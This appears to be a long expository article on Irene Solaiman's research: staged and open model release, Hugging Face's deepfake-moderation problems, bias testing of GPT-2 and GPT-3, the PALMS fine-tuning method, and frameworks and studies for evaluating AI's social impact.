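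The paper also argues that openness would reduce the risk of human extinction in the long-term stage, because more people could work on making AI safe and no single group would hold too much power. But it calls the debate about such advanced AI highly speculative. This is a problem for its conclusion, because if the risks are too speculative to assess, so is the claim that openness reduces them.

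Elizabeth Seger, a researcher in AI governance, said in an interview with the Carnegie Council that people in this debate often argue as if all models had to be open or all closed, when they frequently disagree only about the most capable ones.

The case against publishing weights is much stronger for those models, because a dangerous ability may be discovered only after the weights are public and can't be withdrawn. Holding back the weights of a few frontier models would also make little difference to most users. According to the 2026 Hugging Face post, the median downloaded model had only 406 million parameters in 2025, though automated downloads inflate the numbers for small models.

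Keeping the strongest models closed for a time is useful if people use the time to prepare, even though an open equivalent will often arrive soon anyway. This was part of OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2. A stronger objection is that keeping only the strongest models closed concentrates power where it matters most. A partial answer in the 2024 filing is to let an independent organisation, rather than the developer, decide which researchers get access. However, the company also noted that earlier calls for collective decision-making boards had gone unanswered.

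The first two stages in Eiras and colleagues' scheme assume models roughly like those of 2024. Frontier models have become far more capable since then, so the near-term argument does not automatically apply to the models developers are deciding how to release in 2026.

### Disinformation after GPT-2

In 2019 Solaiman and her colleagues at OpenAI worried about how convincing machine-written news would be. By 2024 Hugging Face gave more weight to cost, personal data and reach. In its filing, the company claimed that models with realistic output are often more expensive to use than people or simpler software, and that states would probably build their own tools instead of relying on open weights. It also cited research suggesting that, in some settings, access to private information about the target matters more than the model's capability.

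The cost argument is less convincing now, because models of the same quality have become cheaper and the best ones are much better. The point about personal data does not depend on prices. A propagandist with detailed voter profiles and an average model may do more damage than one with an excellent model and no profiles.

The company also argued that keeping weights private offers little protection against fake voices. Its example was fake audio of President Biden in January 2024, an election year. ElevenLabs, which runs a hosted voice-cloning service, banned an account blamed for the recording. A host can therefore act against a user, but in this case it did so after the recording was already circulating.

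### Deepfakes on the company's own servers

According to the same filing, the most serious and pressing risk of new models was non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of people made or shared without their consent. In July 2026 the European research group AI Forensics reported that Hugging Face's own site had very few safeguards against such imagery.

The report was about Spaces, small apps that users build and host on Hugging Face. Anyone can open one in a browser and use a model without installing it. In the access framework's terms, a Space makes an available model accessible. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested Spaces in three ways.

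They began with the code of the most-liked Spaces across 14 kinds of generative tasks and used a language model to look for moderation in the Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked their output, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture.

Next they prompted each of the models behind the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces, in one short request, to undress a woman in a picture, and seven did so. To minimise harm, the researchers used an AI-generated picture rather than a photograph of a real woman.

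Finally, they put up their own image-editing Spaces, without advertising them as sexual, and recorded users' requests. Every user got an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of which were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7%, or about 53 requests, targeted a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not marketed the Spaces for sexual use. That is too confident, since they recorded no accounts or internet addresses, to protect users' privacy, and so cannot say how many people sent the requests. Someone who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, and removing exact duplicates would not catch that. The researchers also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. These limits do not affect the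 finding that the apps lacked safeguards.

The company had received earlier warnings. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded models of real people after another site, Civitai, banned such models. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company's head of communications said its team was always working to identify content that broke its rules, and encouraged people to report it.

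On 30 July 2026 Senator Margaret Hassan, the ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive to ask how the company reviewed such apps and how many it had removed, requesting answers by 20 August. Her letter noted that the company had reportedly said it was working to address a "gap" in the safeguards some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the findings to the European Commission and two French bodies.

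The company's technical point may be right, because each Space runs code that its author wrote. But Hugging Face could require a safety check in popular image-editing apps without scanning everything on the site. The few Spaces that checked their output mostly used a free filter that comes with Stable Diffusion. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban, due to start on 2 December, that covers AI systems without reasonable safeguards against such images.

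This case is awkward for the company because it hosted the apps on its own servers and could have removed them or set conditions. Solaiman herself had argued in 2025 that an easy interface can spread misuse more widely than weights that few people can run. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) gives another reason to expect moderation to have an effect. It traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI video to a small number of models, whose variants spread mainly through a few websites. Those sites can make new copies harder to find.

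### Who took up her ideas

The clearest evidence of Solaiman's influence comes from people who name her work. The makers of the European Open Source AI Index say it draws partly on the gradient. Seger recommended the gradient in the Carnegie Council interview for showing how many options lie between open and closed, although the transcript gives Solaiman's name as "Irene Sullivan". Hugging Face's 2024 filing is weaker evidence, since Solaiman worked there. It cites the GPT-2 report as an example of staged release, alongside Meta's LLaMA and Stable Diffusion.

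Other cases show only a resemblance to her ideas. At the Lords hearing, Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai urged the committee to think of "a gradient of openness" before Solaiman had spoken on the subject. He may have taken the phrase from her paper, which was already out, but he did not say so. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), writing in a US law review, call the choice between open and closed a dangerous oversimplification. Lawyers could easily reach that view independently, because software licences have long allowed some uses and forbidden others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats staged release as a way to reduce risk, but that does not show how the idea reached the report.

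It is even harder to credit her with how companies now release their strongest models. Some developers start with a few trusted partners, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but software companies ran limited trials long before 2019. GPT-2's staged release also ended with public weights, whereas a limited release of a closed model usually leads to wider use through an app or API. And OpenAI decided to stage GPT-2's release, so even if a later launch were modeled directly on it, the company would share the credit with Solaiman.

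## Adjusting and measuring a model's effects on people

Solaiman has also studied what models write about people, how to change it, and how to measure a system's wider effects. Like her work on release, this began with GPT-2.

### What GPT-2 wrote about people

OpenAI tested GPT-2 with bias probes, which are prompts chosen to reveal a model's associations. For each prompt, the testers collected at least 100 continuations and sorted them into categories. In the 2019 release report, Solaiman and colleagues gave results for the two largest models.

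When the prompt was about a criminal, GPT-2 mostly wrote about a man. The victims it described were slightly more often men than women, but the men tended to be victims of shootings, beatings or stabbings, and the women of sexual or domestic abuse. It usually described police suspects as white or black. Its text about God was mostly Christian, though some of it moved on to Nietzsche or the video game *World of Warcraft*.

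The team suggested that some of these patterns reflect the world the training text describes. In 2017, for instance, 73% of people arrested in the US were men. Black people made up 27% of those arrested but 13% of the population, so a model that reproduces the content of crime reports will reproduce that imbalance.

The two models did not differ significantly on gender, race or religion, but with 100 continuations per model and results near 50%, a gap has to reach about 14 percentage points to be significant. The paper also warned that a different word, such as "lawbreaker" instead of "suspect", might change the result.

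### The Bengali tests and GPT-3

The language probe was a Bengali sentence meaning "Every day I eat two bananas." GPT-2 usually continued it in English, or in a mixture of English and another script, and the Bengali it produced was gibberish. The largest model used Bengali and related languages more often, but still rarely formed words. The failure is not surprising, since OpenAI had filtered out training documents that were less than half English, but it shows how little the model offered speakers of a major language.

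The report does not name the person who ran this test. A wiki biography credits Solaiman, who is of Bangladeshi descent, and cites *Analytics India Magazine*. It also calls her the first person to test large language models for social bias, citing the same magazine and the news site Rest of World. That claim is hard to verify because it depends on what counts as a large model and as a test. The GPT-2 report found no precedent for a broad analysis of bias in language models, but it cited narrower studies, including one then under review on bias in the sentiment of generated text.

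Solaiman had a small part in the bias analysis of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) thank her in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* for discussions about how to approach and evaluate bias. She is not an author, and the paper credits Sandhini Agarwal with the analysis.

Agarwal's tests were more systematic than the GPT-2 probes. For 83% of the 388 occupations tested, GPT-3 was more likely to continue a phrase such as "The detective was a" with a male word than a female one. The average logarithm of the ratio of female to male probability was −1.11. If these are natural logarithms, a male word was about three times as likely as a female one for a typical job. Adding "competent" before the occupation moved the average to −2.14, making a male word more than eight times as likely, while adding "incompetent" barely changed the original average.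 GPT-3 also used words such as "terrorism" more often with Islam than with other religions.

### Changing behaviour with 80 examples

Solaiman's next project tried to change such behaviour. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on a small set of written examples. She and Christy Dennison contributed equally and did the work at OpenAI, which funded it. The process has seven steps:

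1. Choose sensitive topics. They chose eight, including health, terrorism, relationships and political opinion.
2. Describe how the model should treat each one. On human characteristics, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty or likeability and treat attractiveness as subjective.
3. Write prompts. They wrote 80 questions, 70 of them on broad subjects such as housing in San Francisco. The other ten targeted topics on which the model had done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?"
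4. Write answers that fit the positions. A professional writer produced answers of 40 to 340 words. The one on beauty explains that standards differ between people, cultures and generations.
5. Fine-tune the model on the questions and answers.
6. Evaluate it on new questions.
7. Use the weaknesses found to improve the dataset, and repeat. They did this once.

The finished values-targeted dataset holds at most 27,200 words of answers, less than a short novel.

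Solaiman and Dennison tested eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They compared each fine-tuned model with the original and with a control model fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. They used the control to check whether any well-written text would have the same effect.

Each model answered 40 test questions three times. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. The values-targeted models got higher ratings at every size, and the improvement was largest in the largest models.

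Perspective, an automated tool, estimated the probability that a reader would find each answer toxic. On average, the values-targeted models scored lowest, the control models next and the original models highest. Of all the models, the original with 175 billion parameters scored highest and the values-targeted model of the same size scored lowest.

The word-association tests gave messier results. For each prompt about a gender, religion or race, the researchers generated 800 outputs and identified the most common descriptive word. For women, the top words from the original models included "Mom" and a slur, while those from the values-targeted models included "Independent" but also "Tomboy". The largest model's top word for Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual" after fine-tuning, and some smaller values-targeted models still produced "Terrorism". A single top word is a crude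 measure, but these results show that fine-tuning replaced some biases with others.

Fine-tuning did little damage to the largest model's other abilities. Its accuracy stayed within 1% of the original on 12 of 18 tests and within 3% on the rest. Accuracy fell on 12 of the 18 tests, which could easily be chance.

A more important weakness is in the control dataset, which was made of excerpts, while the values-targeted dataset and the main test both consisted of questions and answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice at answering questions carefully. A better control would have been 80 equally polished answers written without the positions. Still, 34 of the 40 test questions had no close match in the training set, so the models had learned something more general than the answers.

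The authors suggest that the number of examples needed for the same change should fall linearly as model size grows exponentially. This is plausible because, in their main results, the same dataset had more effect on larger models. They do not show how few examples larger models would need.

### Whose values, and in which culture?

Solaiman and Dennison wrote the positions themselves, drawing on US law and international human rights principles. They call this the lens they "felt able to model" and do not present it as universal. The raters worked from a guide to the same positions, so high ratings mean that the model followed those positions, but do not show that people affected by the model would agree with it.

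The process can in principle serve other cultures, because anyone with access to fine-tuning can write a different set of 80 answers. But the experiment covered only US English. The authors suspect that fine-tuning draws out views already present in the training text, and would therefore work less well for cultures that the text barely covers. The Bengali test shows the problem, since fine-tuning on 80 answers about Bangladeshi values would have achieved little with a model that could not write Bengali.

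Solaiman and Dennison call PALMS relatively cheap. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of value conflict in GPT-3, describes it as good progress but says it needs a lot of labour, time and money. Both descriptions are fair, because a single dataset is cheap but making a separate one for every community would be expensive. People within a country also disagree, and Solaiman and Dennison warn that setting one position for a large group can marginalise its minorities.

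The method can also instil bad values. They write that it could in theory support nearly any position. The Middlebury researchers had already fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writings.

Developers now mostly combine fine-tuning on written examples with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. In PALMS, ratings only helped the researchers decide which examples to add. Large developers also write down the desired behaviour first, and some publish long documents on it, though they didn't necessarily take the idea from PALMS. RLHF doesn't settle whose values to use either, since the company still chooses the raters and writes their instructions.

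Solaiman is cautious about claims of success. On The Gradient's podcast in 2023, she discussed her concerns about the marketing of "de-biasing".

Testing across cultures has improved. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes a test of Indian languages and culture for which experts in ten fields, all native-level speakers of the language concerned, wrote the questions and marking criteria. But the test mainly measures whether a model knows a culture, and a model that does can still answer moral questions according to another country's values.

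### What can be tested before anyone uses a system

PALMS dealt with only a few of a model's effects. In *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023), Solaiman, Talat and colleagues tried to list the rest. Thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government met for two workshops, another thirty researchers joined a conference session, and contributors then reviewed the literature for a year. The paper defines social impact as a system's effect on people and society, and concentrates on measurable harms.

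The framework separates what evaluators can test in a base system, meaning one with no particular use yet, from what they can see only once people use it. The base system has seven categories:

| Category | What to measure | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | Harmful associations | Categories such as race vary between cultures |
| Cultural values and sensitive content | Hate speech, political values | Toxicity tools wrongly flag words for minority groups |
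| Disparate performance | Results for each language or group | Small groups have little data |
| Environmental costs | Energy use, carbon emissions | Data centres disclose too little |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal data from training | Confirming a leak may require private records |
| Financial costs | Price of training, hosting and use | Many costs are indirect |
| Data and moderation labour | Pay, conditions, psychological support | Outsourcing hides working conditions |

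The five social categories are trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Each base category contributes to at least one of them. For instance, a biased model may add to discrimination, but only a study of the model in use can show whether it does.

Disparate performance shows how a base test works. Suppose a model answers 90% of English questions correctly and 45% of Bengali ones. If nine-tenths of the test is in English and the rest is in Bengali, its overall score is 85.5%, which looks fine. The framework recommends reporting each group separately, along with measures such as the worst group's score or the ratio of the lowest score to the highest, which here is 0.5.

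Measuring a model's effects is harder for finer groups. Ten languages, two genders and five age bands make 100 combinations, so a test of 2,000 questions has only 20 for each. The categories of social impact also overlap. For example, a model may split text in a language that is rare in its training data into more tokens, so speakers of that language pay more per request for worse answers.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), from Google DeepMind, presents a framework with three layers: a system's capabilities, people's interaction with it, and its effects on society. The middle layer is a useful addition because a developer can study a few hundred users before a wide release, long before any effect on a whole society appears.

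### What developers report

The framework led to the EvalEval Coalition, a research group hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI. The coalition held a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024 and then began to check how often anyone carries out such evaluations.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They also interviewed ten people who work for model developers. Solaiman was one of six advisers on the paper. The researchers scored each of the seven base categories from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation).

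Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The developers' figure probably includes reports they published later, because the paper's quarterly scores for the 186 release reports average about 0.56.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. The team found outside studies by searching for evaluations in each category, so the studies in the sample generally had something to report, while developers' release reports counted even if they didn't address the category. The low developer scores are still informative without the comparison. Only about 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned the labour of data workers and moderators at all.

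Reporting on environmental impact fell from an average of 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Bias reporting also declined, though it recovered in the last quarter studied. Developers had shown they could report energy use, so difficulty alone does not explain the drop. One interviewee said companies avoid the subject because they don't want to look bad. Another said companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulators.

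Hugging Face itself averaged 0.43, below Anthropic (0.51), OpenAI (0.74) and Google (1.30). A company that argues for openness partly because it allows scrutiny should do better. But the scores measure how detailed the reporting is, and a detailed report can describe a poor test or a harmful model.

In 2026 the coalition turned to evaluation results in general, most of which concern capabilities. It released Every Eval Ever, a shared format for recording results. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) describes the format as a response to costly, fragmented data. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) then combined about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Solaiman was again among the senior authors.

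The study found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or how much randomness the model was allowed. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of the missing settings may exist in documents that the database did not include, but that hardly helps a reader trying to compare two models.

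### Effects that resist a standard test

A common format doesn't help if people disagree about what to measure. In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should work as social scientists do, moving from a broad idea to an explicit definition, then to a test and finally to scores. If the worry is that chatbots reduce trust in news, for example, trust could mean what people say in a survey, which sources they read or whether they check a claim, and a chatbot might change one of these without affecting the others.

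Solaiman largely accepts this objection. The 2023 framework states that bias evaluation cannot be fully standardised or static. In a podcast interview with the technology company Siili, she said that evaluators can check a model that values houses for unequal treatment of neighbourhoods, but that a generative model's uses are open-ended, which makes it much harder to decide what is fair.

Government testers have a similar problem. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, an international network of evaluators agreed that they should test whole systems as well as models, but had not decided how to do so.

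Effects on jobs or politics are even harder to measure, because no one can observe the same country without the technology. Energy use and moderators' pay are easier to measure, and the main obstacle is that companies keep the figures private.

### Safety and ethics

AI safety researchers have concentrated on making systems reliable and preventing catastrophes, while AI ethics researchers have concentrated on fairness, accountability and harms that are already happening. Solaiman treats these as overlapping problems, though she has shown this more through her choice of projects than by arguing for it explicitly. PALMS describes reducing racist and sexist output as progress on alignment, the safety field's term for making a model follow intended values. FWD50's biography lists alignment, fairness and misuse together as her research subjects. In her 2025 talk on access, at an event run by the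 safety organisation FAR.AI, Solaiman said that poor monitoring of neglected languages on social media had had devastating results.

Her collaborators also come from both fields. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety co-wrote the access paper, and the social impact paper has contributors from OpenAI and from DAIR, an institute that often criticises large AI companies. PALMS acknowledges feedback from both Timnit Gebru, a prominent ethics researcher, and Jan Leike, known for work on alignment. People who work on a paper together, or comment on one, may still disagree about which risks matter most.

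This range is unusual. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields.

Some researchers think the two agendas compete. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe the reaction to a March 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to pause training their most advanced systems for six months. Critics working on AI's social harms said the letter gave speculative risks too much attention and ignored harms the industry was already causing.

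Others think the priorities do differ. A contributor to *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that ethics deals with bounded problems, whereas alignment has no clear solution and its failure could be unboundedly bad. Someone who believes this has a reason to fund alignment first, even if both fields would benefit from better tests. *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI*, a post on the same forum, argues that attention to extreme risks increases action on present harms, and that the two fields' policy recommendations hardly differ. The post was written for a course on AI safety, so it presents one side's view.

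Solaiman's case is strongest on methods. Both fields need access to models, repeatable tests and honest reporting, and a bias researcher gains as much from these as someone studying biological weapons. But sharing methods doesn't settle how the fields divide money and staff. Reuel and colleagues excluded from their data the evaluations that developers had carried out jointly with outside groups such as METR and UK AISI, because these covered subjects such as biosecurity instead of the seven social categories.
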